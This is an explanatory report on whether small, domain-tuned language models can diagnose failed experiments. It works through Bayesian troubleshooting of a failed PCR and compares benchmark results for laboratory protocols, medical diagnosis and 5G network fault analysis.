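# Can small domain-tuned AI models troubleshoot failed experiments?

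## What troubleshooting an experiment involves, and what a small domain-tuned model is

Troubleshooting means finding out why an experiment or a piece of equipment has not behaved as expected, and then fixing the problem. Partipilo, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Teaching troubleshooting skills to graduate students* that researchers do this all the time but rarely receive formal training in it. Language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, and often from images too) can suggest causes when a researcher describes a failure to them. The most capable ones are very large and run in data centres. A much smaller model, further trained on data from one field, would cost far less and could run on a computer in the laboratory. Whether it could also troubleshoot depends on the task, because people use that word for several tasks, some much harder than others.

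### From symptom to repair

Partipilo and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin run an exercise that isolates troubleshooting skill well. The leader, an experienced researcher, invents an experiment that has gone wrong and presents its results on a slide or two. The students may ask factual questions, such as the colour of a solution or when someone bought a reagent. They may not ask whether a given thing is the culprit, because in a real lab only another experiment would answer that. They have to agree on one experiment to run. The leader supplies the result, and the group either names the cause or proposes another experiment, usually up to three. They also may not redesign the experiment to avoid the fault, because then nobody would learn what went wrong.

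Here, "adaptive troubleshooting" means finding the cause of a failure by repeating that cycle of forming hypotheses, choosing a check, reading the result and revising. In one session, the invented experiment tested how many cells survive contact with a protein, and its readings were too high and widely scattered. During the opening discussion, someone with experience of such tests suggested that the washing was sucking up cells. The group first proposed skipping the washing steps, then saw from the protocol that this would add its own background noise. They next proposed an extra wash, with slow and careful pipetting, alongside a control, and this exposed the fault. Several people mimed how to hold the pipette. Such practical know-how, which people rarely write down, is called tacit knowledge, and a model that learns from text can learn it only where somebody has written it down.

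*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) gave the loop a formal vocabulary in describing a program that troubleshoots digital circuits. A symptom is any mismatch between predictions and observations, and a candidate is a hypothesis about how the device differs from its design. The paper's example circuit has three multipliers and two adders. One output should be 12 but is 10, and the other is correct. Only two parts could each cause this on their own, an adder and one of the multipliers that feed it, so the most useful next measurement is on the wire between them. If any number of the five parts may be broken at once, there are 32 possible combinations of working and broken parts.

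Their method assumes that faults don't come and go, that measuring doesn't disturb the device, and that the design is correct, so the troubleshooter can attribute any mismatch between design and device to the device. These assumptions often fail in a laboratory. The last is doubtful in research, where Partipilo and colleagues think most troubleshooting concerns experiments whose correct outcome nobody knows in advance, such as a newly developed assay.

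Troubleshooting also includes fixing the fault. In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, Breese and Heckerman (2013) assume that the owner of a broken device wants it working again at the least cost. Their procedure therefore includes repairing a part on suspicion, or changing the set-up to see what happens (for instance, printing locally to find out whether the network is at fault). After each action, the procedure updates the probabilities of the possible faults and plans again. In the simplest case, where exactly one part is faulty and the troubleshooter can inspect each part directly, the cheapest plan is to inspect the parts in descending order of probability of fault divided by cost of inspection.

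### One failed PCR, worked through

PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, copies a chosen stretch of DNA. The researcher mixes a DNA sample (the template) with an enzyme, the chemical building blocks of DNA, and two primers (short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts). A machine then repeatedly heats and cools the mixture. To see whether the copying worked, she runs the product through a gel, which sorts DNA by length, and stains it. Copied DNA shows up as a band, but suppose none appears.

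Suppose also that, from past experience, she assigns probabilities to four causes: 0.4 to a missing reagent, 0.3 to a bad template, 0.2 to a wrong temperature and 0.1 to a failed stain. These figures are made up, but *Protocol for marker-free genome editing in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using universal donor templates*, a guide to working with baker's yeast, lists a poor template concentration and missing or expired ingredients as the usual reasons for an empty lane.

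Bayes' rule tells her how to revise these numbers when a result comes in:

P(cause | result) = P(result | cause) × P(cause) ÷ P(result)

The probability of each cause rises or falls depending on how likely that cause made what she saw. Her first check needs no extra experiment, because the gel already has a size ladder next to the sample. The ladder is a ready-made mixture of DNA fragments of known lengths. It would be invisible if the stain had failed, but visible under the other three causes. She can see the ladder, so the probability of a failed stain drops to zero. She then divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.9, which gives 4/9 for the reagent, 3/9 for the template and 2/9 for the temperature.

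Choosing the next check needs a second formula. Entropy measures how much uncertainty a set of probabilities contains:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a check, the quantity at the centre of the review by Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, is the entropy now minus the entropy that will remain, on average, once the result is in:

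Gain(check) = H(causes) − Σ P(result) × H(causes | result)

Her uncertainty about the three remaining causes is 1.53 bits. She considers a control reaction with the same batch of reagents and the same temperatures, but with a template she knows is good. It will work only if the old template was the cause, so it has a 1/3 chance of producing a band. A band would leave no uncertainty. If there is no band, the probabilities become 2/3 for the reagent and 1/3 for the temperature, which leaves 0.92 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore 2/3 × 0.92, or 0.61 bits, so she can expect the control to remove 1.53 − 0.61, or about 0.92 bits.

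| Cause | At the start | Ladder visible | Control gives a band | Control gives no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reagent | 0.4 | 4/9 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Bad template | 0.3 | 3/9 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong temperature | 0.2 | 2/9 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Failed stain | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Working biologists reason the same way without the fractions. McConnell, Jarrett and colleagues (2026) wrote *Dietary DNA Metabarcoding From Animal Fecal Samples*, a guide to finding out what animals eat from the DNA in their droppings. They advise suspecting the sample if the positive control works, and the pipetting, reagents, machine settings or staining if it does not. A bad sample may contain degraded DNA or a substance that blocks the reaction. To tell which, they suggest adding control DNA to the sample and running it again. If that fails, a substance is blocking the reaction, and the fix is to purify the DNA further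 or use less of it.

By information gain, a tube with fresh reagents and the old template is a better single check than the template control. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) note in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* that when each cause fixes the answer to a yes-or-no check in advance, the gain is highest where the two answers are equally likely. The fresh-reagent tube has a 4/9 chance of working, which is closer to one half, and it yields 0.99 bits. In practice she would run both tubes side by side, a plan that scoring one tube at a time would never produce. A band from the template control points to the template, a band from the fresh-reagent tube points to the reagents, and no band from either points to the temperature, so one run resolves all 1.53 bits.

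The time a test takes can change the order again. Reading the temperature settings off the machine yields only 0.76 bits, but it takes a minute, while another PCR takes hours. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) defines the value of a test as the expected improvement in the decision minus the expected cost of the test, which here is time. She should check the machine first, and also reread her protocol. Sigma-Aldrich, a laboratory supplier, describes a postdoctoral researcher who ran several failing PCRs before realising that the mix contained no DNA building blocks.

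Real checks are also less reliable than these. If the template control fails one time in ten even when the old template was to blame, its expected gain falls to about 0.72 bits, and after an empty lane the probability that the old template was to blame is still about 0.05. That is small, but a troubleshooter who has permanently ruled out the template can't reconsider it later.

This reasoning assumes that the list of causes is complete. New England Biolabs' *Taq PCR Kit Troubleshooting Guide* puts poor primer design first among the causes of a missing product, but it is not among the four causes above. If the primers are at fault, both of her tubes fail, and she would wrongly calculate that the temperature is to blame with complete certainty. Also swapping in primers with a good record, as Sigma-Aldrich's *Troubleshooting PCR and RT-PCR Amplification* recommends, would protect her from that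 mistake, though a band would then leave her unsure whether the template or the primers were to blame. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as its model matches the process that produces the data. Bayes' rule can redistribute belief among the causes someone has thought of, but thinking of another cause is a separate ability.

### Three tasks that share one name

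Closed-list diagnosis means choosing the cause of a failure from a fixed set of candidates. The PCR problem becomes closed-list diagnosis if the model is given the four causes and told that the answer is among them. This is the easiest task to score, and a model can do well at it by learning which symptoms usually go with which causes.

In open-ended diagnosis, the model isn't given the list and has to produce the candidate itself, which is considerably harder. *Operon-S1* (2026), a paper on software for biomedical AI agents, describes the usual written form, in which the model reads a protocol and a reported failure and must name the step that caused the failure and the change that would fix it. But whoever wrote the report has already decided which observations were worth making and which details to mention, so a good report can contain much of the diagnosis.

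In interactive diagnosis, the model chooses which checks to run and sees only the results it asks for. It is the only one of the three tasks that tests the whole loop. The most direct research on this difference comes from medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced a test in which a second language model has the patient's file and provides findings on request. The paper argues that one-turn multiple-choice tests risk overstating competence because they hide faults such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately.

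*Hx2Dx* (2026) tested models on the same medical cases twice, once with the full case file and once where they had to gather the evidence through conversation. Every model was less accurate in conversation, and even the two with the smallest losses fell by about 25 percentage points. The ranking also changed. GPT Luna 6 led on the full files with 83.9%, while GLM 5.3 Flash, which was second on the full files, came first in conversation. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) reports an average fall of roughly 20% in a similar comparison, and the models that fell most had also gathered relatively little of the evidence.

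Part of this loss reflects missing information rather than poor judgement, since a complete file includes test results that may reveal the answer. Diagnosing a patient also differs from troubleshooting an experiment. Still, neither point easily explains the change in ranking, so a model's score on written cases is weak evidence of how well it would choose checks at the bench.

### What makes a model small, and what tuning does to it

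A language model is a very large formula, and its parameters are the numbers in it that training adjusts. The more parameters a model has, the more memory it needs. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a recent small model, gives a total of about 29.6 billion parameters. At the common precision of 16 bits each, they would take up about 59 gigabytes. Meta also supplies a version that stores them at roughly 4 bits each, which takes up about 15 gigabytes and leaves working room on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

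There is no agreed size limit for a small model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 12 billion parameters, sometimes extending to about 20 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives no number and defines small models as those that run on consumer, mobile or edge hardware. In this report, a small model has up to about 32 billion parameters and can run on one or a few graphics cards. A frontier generalist is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time.

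A domain-tuned model is a general model trained further on data from one field or task. Developers can do this in several ways and often combine them.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. For troubleshooting, these might be past failures paired with an expert's diagnosis, or full records of which check the expert chose at each turn. The model learns to produce what the expert would probably have written next. It can learn the expert's reasoning only if the examples include it.

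Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and strengthens whatever produced the better ones. It can therefore reward a good sequence of checks that no expert wrote down. However, somebody has to know the true cause of each failure to score the attempts.

Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Meta built Muse Glimmer this way from its much more capable Muse Spark, first training the small model to match the large one's predictions of the next piece of text. The small model then went through supervised fine-tuning, followed by a stage in which the large model graded its attempts word by word, and reinforcement learning. Because a small model can learn from a larger one, it is harder to judge what it can do from its parameter count alone.

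Li and colleagues tuned a model specifically to choose checks. They wrote a simple program that keeps explicit probabilities and always asks the question with the highest expected information gain, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on records of the program solving puzzles. In one puzzle, the player must identify three hidden logic circuits by testing inputs. Tuning raised the share of games in which the model identified all three from zero to 93%. But the skill did not carry over to a family of puzzles absent from its training. The puzzles also come with a complete list of possible answers and almost noiseless replies, so they are much more like the PCR table than like work at the bench.

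A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters, run the model and train it further. Muse Glimmer has open weights, and Meta's licence allows others to adapt it.

Small models appeal to ordinary laboratories because they are cheap and can run locally, which keeps unpublished data in the building. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, and that fine-tuning takes a few hours on graphics processors. Small models also matter to those who judge the risks of releasing open-weight models. A model that helps with failed experiments might help somebody who means harm, so both OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) include written tests of troubleshooting in biology.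 Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them, and the downloaders can train the model further. If a modest amount of domain data is enough to teach adaptive troubleshooting, a test of the model as released will understate what it could do after more training. If the skill depends mostly on scale, there is less reason to worry about further training, but also less reason to expect that a small local model can help a laboratory troubleshoot.

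## The view that troubleshooting needs a large general model

On this view, field-specific data will not make a small model good at troubleshooting, because finding the cause of a failure takes too many kinds of knowledge and skill at once. No single paper makes the full case, so readers have to piece the dispute together from papers that mostly do not address one another and often measure something other than troubleshooting.

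Two papers come closest to this view. In *BioProBench*, a large test of how well language models handle laboratory protocols, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) suggest that reasoning about procedures is "an emergent property of larger models", one that appears only once a model is big enough. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests models on visual evidence from experiments, concludes that real experimental settings require broad image understanding and flexible reasoning from evidence, as well as domain-specific training.

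### The argument from breadth

Experiments often fail for reasons that have little to do with their subject. In Partipilo and colleagues' cell-survival exercise, a biological test gave scattered readings because of how someone handled a pipette. An empty PCR lane could come from a contaminant that blocks the enzyme, a heating block that runs cold, or a tube that someone forgot to fill. A model limited to molecular biology may never suggest checking the heating block.

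Suppose three in ten of a laboratory's failures have causes outside its field. A model that covered every cause inside the field and none outside it could diagnose at most seven in ten, however well it chose its checks. It might also fail to flag the other three as outside its coverage, as with the faulty primers in the PCR example.

The evidence is also rarely just text. It can be a gel image, a curve from an instrument, a bubble or a cloudy solution. And by the fifth attempt, the troubleshooter has to remember what changed each time, which results came from the old batch of enzyme, and which causes a single unreliable control seemed to rule out.

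Finally, proponents of this view argue that narrow training on examples that pair symptoms with causes prepares a model for common failures, which suppliers' guides already cover. Diagnosing an unusual failure requires a check that can distinguish between the remaining possible causes, and these examples don't include such checks.

The argument is strongest when a problem involves all four demands at once. If a model met each demand 80% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would meet all four only 41% of the time. At 95% each, it would meet all four 81% of the time. So a moderate advantage on each demand could become a large advantage on the whole job.

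### What BioProBench found

BioProBench is the most direct evidence for the view. Liu and colleagues collected 26,933 protocols from six sources, covering 16 areas of biology, and turned them into 556,171 items. The correct answers come from the protocols. A language model wrote the wrong options and planted small errors, and experts reviewed every item in the test set. In July 2026 the team cut the collection to 22,413 protocols and 523,784 items to comply with licences. The scores below predate that change.

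There are five tasks, each with about 1,000 test items. The first is answering multiple-choice questions about doses, settings and operations, and the second is putting shuffled steps back in order. In the third, error correction, the model mostly has to judge whether a step is right or contains a planted error, such as an altered number. The fourth is writing a protocol. The fifth repeats the error-correction and writing tasks, but the model must set out its reasoning first.

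Liu and colleagues tested ten general models and three biomedical ones: BioMedGPT-10B, BioMistral-7B and its variant BioMistral-7B-DARE. The numbers in the names are billions of parameters. In the January 2026 version of the paper, the biomedical models have moved to an appendix, but the conclusion about them is the same. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the biomedical models and two of the general ones, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller QwQ-32B.

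| Model | Questions | Exact order of steps | Spotting errors | Spotting errors after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3 | 51.8 | 64.8 | 68.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.7 | 44.5 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| BioMedGPT-10B | 20.2 | 2.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| BioMistral-7B | 21.1 | 4.2 | 49.8 | 47.4 |
| BioMistral-7B-DARE | 27.9 | 6.4 | 50.1 | 51.2 |

The biomedical models also did worse at writing protocols. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general models, reproduced about 43% of the steps in the reference protocols, compared with 19% for BioMedGPT and 3% for BioMistral-7B.

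Some of this gap comes from failure to follow instructions. BioMedGPT gave no usable answer to 53% of the questions and 91% of the ordering problems. If the scoring counts those as wrong, BioMedGPT was right on about 43% of the questions it answered, which is still far behind Gemini. Spotting errors without written reasoning is a cleaner comparison, because the biomedical models almost always gave a usable answer. They did about as well as a coin toss, but the best general model managed only 65%, so large models had not mastered the task either.

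It is also closer to proofreading than to troubleshooting. The model judges a given step, but doesn't have to explain a failed result or choose what to check. When the models wrote out their reasoning, another language model judged whether it matched the actual flaw. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 45%, so a model that correctly flags a bad step may not identify what is wrong with it.

QwQ-32B's results count against the claim about size. At 32 billion parameters it is a small model here, yet it came within two points of Gemini at spotting errors and slightly outscored GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model, at both spotting errors and ordering steps. If procedural reasoning emerges with size, it had already emerged at 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B's written reasoning matched the actual flaw only 23% of the time, about half DeepSeek-R1's rate, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, at 21%.

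The biomedical models are smaller still, but they date from 2023 and 2024, while QwQ-32B dates from 2025 and was trained specifically to reason through problems. BioProBench therefore can't separate the effects of size, age and reasoning training.

### Too few parameters, or the wrong data?

Liu and colleagues also suggest that biomedical models may score poorly because of their training data rather than their size. These models learn mostly from research literature, which mainly reports findings. Protocols describe what to do, in what order and in what quantity, but even they may say little about failed attempts. General models improved substantially when Liu and colleagues let them look up relevant protocols from the collection, so the larger models also lacked some procedural knowledge.

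*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Thoth, a model trained on tasks built from about 12,000 protocols. Troubleshooting was one of the eight types of task. Thoth beat GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on BioProBench's questions and error correction. This reverses the earlier result, but Sun and colleagues warn that test material may have leaked into the training data. The risk is real because Thoth's training data and BioProBench both include protocols from Nature Protocols, Bio-protocol and Protocols.io.

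Thoth's training also leaves part of the breadth argument unanswered. During reinforcement learning, Thoth earned a higher score the more closely its protocol matched a reference in the number of steps, their order, and the materials and settings in each. This rewards a model for writing the standard procedure correctly, but not for proposing an informative check when that procedure has failed.

Comparisons in other fields help separate the effect of specialization from the effect of size. *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of materials research problems, includes the same model before and after training on the field. The model has 35 billion parameters, just over the limit for a small model. Its score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, which is within the margin of error of the 53.7% scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) compares two 32-billion-parameter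 models on health queries. The general reasoning model did 3 to 12% worse than the one tuned to reason about the domain.

These are good results for domain tuning, but both tests cover only the field the model trained on, where a specialist may do well even if the breadth argument is right. That argument's prediction is about failures that start outside the field, and neither test includes them.

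The evidence is mixed even within a single field. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, found that strong general models gave the most correct answers to open-ended astronomy questions, and concluded that the value of specialisation depends on the task. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, reports that smaller specialised models often beat very large general ones, partly because domain rules strictly limit the paths a specialised model's reasoning can take. Anyone persuaded by the breadth argument would see those limits as a weakness in troubleshooting, because experiments can fail for reasons that no rule of molecular biology covers, such as a badly held pipette.

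More training does not guarantee success at troubleshooting either. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that a version of the 120-billion-parameter model, trained further for a 2025 risk assessment, scored below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, a written test of protocol troubleshooting. Every other model in the comparison also scored below it.

### Which parts of the argument depend on size

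The claim about missing hypotheses conflates the effects of narrow tuning with those of small size. A domain-tuned model has learned some chemistry, statistics and engineering before tuning begins. Tuning may erase some of that knowledge, but a small model may also have learned less of it to begin with.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a fairly good test of the second drawback, because they differ about sixfold in size and OpenAI trained them with similar methods. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the smaller model scored 98.7% with tools and the larger 97.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the smaller model scored 71.5% without tools and the larger 80.1%. Tools narrowed that gap only slightly, to about seven points. In the model card, OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on such knowledge-heavy tests to its size. On these tests, size seems to limit what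 a model knows more than how well it reasons. If rare causes of failure are the kind of knowledge that a small model lacks, the need to know them is the part of the breadth argument that most plausibly depends on size.

Both gpt-oss models accept only text, so even the larger one, with 117 billion parameters, can't read an image of a gel. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%, against 37.3% for 24 general models. One of the four, Intern-S2 Preview, scored only 29.0% despite having 397 billion parameters, so the shortfall looks more like a result of how developers have trained specialised models so far than of their size. The averages also mix models of different sizes and generations, which makes it hard to say how much of the gap comes from specialisation.

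A long history need not favour the larger model either. Both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models can take in about 131,000 tokens (short pieces of text), so the small one can hold as long a laboratory record as the large one. Using that record well is harder than holding it. On BioProBench's ordering task, even the best model, a large general one, got sharply worse as the number of steps grew. This is weak evidence about whether a small model would lose track sooner over several days of failed attempts.

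*SciTrust 2.0* (2025) is the most relevant general evidence on choosing which checks to run. It compares general and science-specialised models on scientific knowledge and logical reasoning. The general models scored higher on both, with a larger lead on logical reasoning. This would be expected if specialised training taught familiar answers better than it taught how to work something out. Size is again a poor explanation for the gap, because one of the specialised models, Galactica, has 120 billion parameters. But Galactica dates from 2022 and the general models from 2025, so much of the gap may be due to progress in training methods.

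Developers can also change what the training teaches. Li and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model learned to choose good questions, so a model of that size can learn the skill. But it failed on unfamiliar puzzles, which a defender of the breadth argument could blame on the limits of narrow training, and a critic on training records that covered too few kinds of puzzle. To settle this, researchers would have to train a small model and a large one on the same varied troubleshooting records, then test both on a kind of failure that neither had seen.

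## The view that domain data is enough to teach the skill

The opposing view is that a small model can learn to troubleshoot one field from enough diagnosed cases, because most diagnosis is recognising a familiar failure. The best evidence comes from mobile networks, where small tuned models have outscored much larger general ones at identifying the cause of a fault.

### The argument from recurring failures

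Laboratories repeat the same procedures, so they tend to repeat the same mistakes. Suppliers can print useful troubleshooting guides for PCR because customers keep getting empty lanes for the same few reasons. Experts also seem to recognise many failures without working them out. In the cell-survival exercise, someone familiar with that kind of test suspected the washing steps before the group had run any checks. That person had learned which causes usually go with which symptoms, and a language model can learn the same associations from written cases.

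This also answers the worry about breadth. A biologist who has seen or read about a few PCRs that failed because a heating block ran cold can suspect that cause without understanding heating elements. If a field's records include failures with causes from outside the field, a model tuned on those records can learn those causes too.

Suppose the ten most common causes account for 80% of a laboratory's failures, and a tuned model recognises them 90% of the time. It would identify the right cause in 72% of all failures without working out an unfamiliar one. That might be enough for cheap local help. But staff can often fix the familiar failures themselves, so the other 28% probably includes many of the cases where they most want help.

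The argument depends on how often failures recur, which varies between labs. A facility that runs the same assay every day is much better placed to collect repeat examples than a group developing a new one. It also depends on how many diagnosed cases a model needs, and on whether the model learns to diagnose from them or only to spot superficial cues.

### Training small models on 5G faults

Engineers check a mobile network by driving a phone around and logging its connection. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*, simulated such drives to create a set of cases called TeleLogs. In every case, the phone's download speed falls below 600 megabits per second (Mbps). The model gets a second-by-second log of the drive, with the signal strength, the download speed and the cell (the area one antenna serves) that the phone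 is using. It also gets a table of antenna positions, tilts and other settings. It must then choose one of eight causes:

- The car is travelling faster than 40 km/h.
- The antenna tilts too far down, which weakens coverage at the far end of the cell.
- The cell's coverage stretches beyond 1 km, where its signal is poor.
- Neighbouring cells at other sites interfere on the same frequency.
- Two neighbouring cells have clashing identity numbers (the same remainder after division by 30).
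- The phone switches between cells too often.
- The thresholds for switching cells are wrong.
- The network allots the phone too little capacity.

GSMA (2025), the trade association of mobile operators, reports that TeleLogs has more than 2,000 training cases and 800 test cases. If the causes are equally common, each has at least 250 training examples.

Sana and colleagues trained three general models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They started with supervised fine-tuning, which required worked explanations, but each case came only with the name of its cause. So they had two open reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, attempt the training cases. Some prompts instructed the model to rule out causes one by one, and others to assume each cause in turn and look for a contradiction. Another model took the majority answer and, if it was right, rewrote the reasoning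 as a short, orderly diagnosis. They discarded the wrong answers and trained the Qwen2.5 models to imitate the rewritten diagnoses.

The two reasoning models were not very good teachers, since each was right on only about 34% of the test cases. If a model with that accuracy guesses at random among eight causes whenever it can't work out the answer, more than a quarter of its correct answers are luck. The special prompts and the vote may have improved on this, but checking only the final answer can't separate a lucky guess from a sound diagnosis.

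Then came reinforcement learning. The model attempted each case eight times and earned one point for naming the right cause and nothing otherwise. The training method compares each attempt with the average of its group:

Advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two correct attempts each get +1.73 and the six wrong ones each get −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the correct ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, their scores provide no training signal. The scores never include credit for the quality of the model's explanation.

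The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

| Model size | Before training | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement only | Both | Both, reshuffled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 11.3 | 19.6 | 19.8 | 87.6 | 75.9 |
| 7 billion | 12.1 | 48.4 | 39.2 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| 32 billion | 18.9 | 49.5 | 91.3 | 95.9 | 93.2 |

All three trained models far outscored Qwen3-32B, the best untuned model in the comparison at 33.8%. Even the smallest did much better than its teachers, so it can't simply have copied them.

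The figure for the smallest model is uncertain. Sana and colleagues give 87.56% in their table but 80.41% in their text, and don't explain the difference. They also describe the model's improvement as sevenfold, which fits the lower number better.

The smallest model gained little from either kind of training alone, probably because it started at chance. Most of its correct attempts would have been guesses, so reinforcement learning had little sound reasoning to strengthen until fine-tuning supplied some. The largest model reached 91.3% with reinforcement learning alone, without seeing any borrowed explanations. On this task, a model's size seems to determine how much help it needs to learn the skill more than whether it can learn it.

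The reshuffled questions tested whether the models had learned to diagnose or had picked up superficial cues. Sana and colleagues changed the numbering of the causes, the order of the tables and other details irrelevant to the fault. The smallest model's error rate rose from 12% to 24%, and the largest model's from 4% to 7%. They take the scores above 75% as a sign of robust causal reasoning. That seems a little generous to the two smaller models, because the faults had not changed. But the smallest model's 76% score is more than twice what the untuned models managed, so it had also learned a good deal about the faults.

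### One network fault, worked through

The paper includes one complete diagnosis by the 32-billion-parameter model. During a short drive, the download speed drops from 600 Mbps to 0.14 Mbps, then rises to only 13.23 Mbps while the phone uses cell 919. The phone then switches to cell 737, and the speed passes 1,000 Mbps within a few seconds.

The model first goes through the causes it can check directly. The car never exceeds 34 km/h, the phone is less than 100 metres from the antenna, it switches cells only once, and it has enough capacity. The identity numbers leave remainders of 19 and 17 when divided by 30, so they don't clash. Both cells belong to the same base station, which rules out interference from another site.

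Too much tilt is harder to rule out. The antenna points 12 degrees down and has a narrow beam, which could weaken coverage far away, but the phone is only about 5 to 20 metres from it. The model chooses the remaining option, that a neighbouring cell provides higher throughput, and adds that the phone should have switched to cell 737 sooner.

This is a sensible process of elimination that an engineer could follow, but the explanation is less sound than the answer. It cites weak coverage from cell 919, although in the log, the signal from 919 before the switch was about as strong as the signal from 737 after it. Training would not have discouraged this mistake, because the reward depended only on the chosen cause.

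The answer also doesn't include a fix. The corresponding entry in the paper's general list of causes is a misconfigured threshold for switching cells, but the option in the question mostly restates what the log shows. An engineer would still have to find out which threshold is wrong.

### How much of the task is applying rules

In TeleLogs, the model picks a cause from a fixed list and gets all the evidence at once. Each case has one symptom and one correct cause, and the model never has to decide what to measure next.

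Much of the remaining work is comparing numbers with thresholds. Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, point out that fixed checks on speed, capacity, number of switches and distance can each settle a case. If the eight causes are equally common and the checks make no mistakes, these four checks would settle half of the cases. Guessing among the other four causes would bring accuracy to 62.5%. So a short program with no training could beat every untuned model that Sana and colleagues tested.

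Zhou and colleagues at Samsung built these checks into the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They condensed each log into a summary with figures such as the car's top speed and the number of switches. The model then learned to write the result of each check, explain what remained and name the cause. It scored 94.2% on TeleLogs. With the summaries but without the written checks, it scored 25.6%, and with raw logs and answers alone, it scored 0.7%.

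That last figure is so far below chance that most of the answers were probably unusable rather than wrong. The other baselines may also be too low, since Zhou and colleagues measured 12.6% for untuned Qwen3-32B, while Sana and colleagues measured 33.8%. Even so, the difference between 25.6% and 94.2% suggests that people supplied much of the skill by deciding which checks matter and in what order to make them. The result is encouraging for a laboratory whose experts can write such rules, but it doesn't show that diagnosed cases alone are enough to teach the skill.

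Most of the remaining errors were among causes that look alike in the data, such as excessive tilt, overlapping coverage and a stronger neighbouring cell. An engineer who couldn't tell these apart would take another measurement, which TeleLogs doesn't allow.

Zhou and colleagues also trained and tested the method on TelecomTS, a set of recordings from a 5G network in a laboratory. The method scored 64.7%, far better than any alternative they tried but 30 points below its TeleLogs result. They leave previously unseen faults and incidents from real operators to future work. The organisers of a Zindi competition that uses the TeleLogs data also describe generalising to unseen faults and entirely new networks as a significant challenge.

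### How frontier models score on TeleLogs

Sana and colleagues compared their models only with open ones, so their paper doesn't show whether a frontier generalist would have done as well without tuning. GSMA partly filled that gap in October 2025 with a comparison in which GPT-5 scored 80.0% on TeleLogs, the best result among the frontier generalists. AT&T's fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma beat every other model in the comparison. Those models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, according to AT&T's chief data officer, quoted by IEEE ComSoc.

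This result supports domain tuning, but GPT-5's score also shows that a general model can do well on a specialised task. Its score is more than double the 34% of the best open model in the original study. The discrepancy over the smallest Qwen model's score also matters more as a result, because that model would be clearly ahead of GPT-5 at 87.6% but would only match it at 80.4%.

GSMA's *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* has scores from January 2026 for more models, each on 100 questions. GPT-5.2 scored 75%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57% and the small Ministral 8B scored 19%. The larger of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models scored 46% and the smaller scored 38%, but with so few questions a gap of that size could easily be chance. The figures are also hard to compare across sources. In *Questions about this leaderboard*, a user called htkong noted that two leaderboards for these tests gave quite different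 scores for the same model. All these general models are now at least ten months old, so current ones may well do better.

Larger telecoms models have since led the overall ranking. In June 2026, Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard* reported an average of 89.6% for TelecomGPT-R1, an open model with 27 billion parameters. That was the highest average of any model up to then, open or closed. AT&T's OTel 2.0 later took the lead. It has 31 billion parameters, and AT&T trained it further on 400 billion tokens of telecoms text, according to Powell in *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live*. Both models are small by this report's definition. But the average also covers telecoms knowledge, mathematics and the sorting of technical documents, so it isn't a measure of diagnosis.

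### Thoth, a small model for laboratory protocols

Biology has no equivalent of TeleLogs, which has thousands of faults labelled with causes from a simple list. The closest attempt to teach a small model laboratory procedure is Thoth, which Sun and colleagues built on Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. They also made a 4-billion-parameter version, Thoth-mini.

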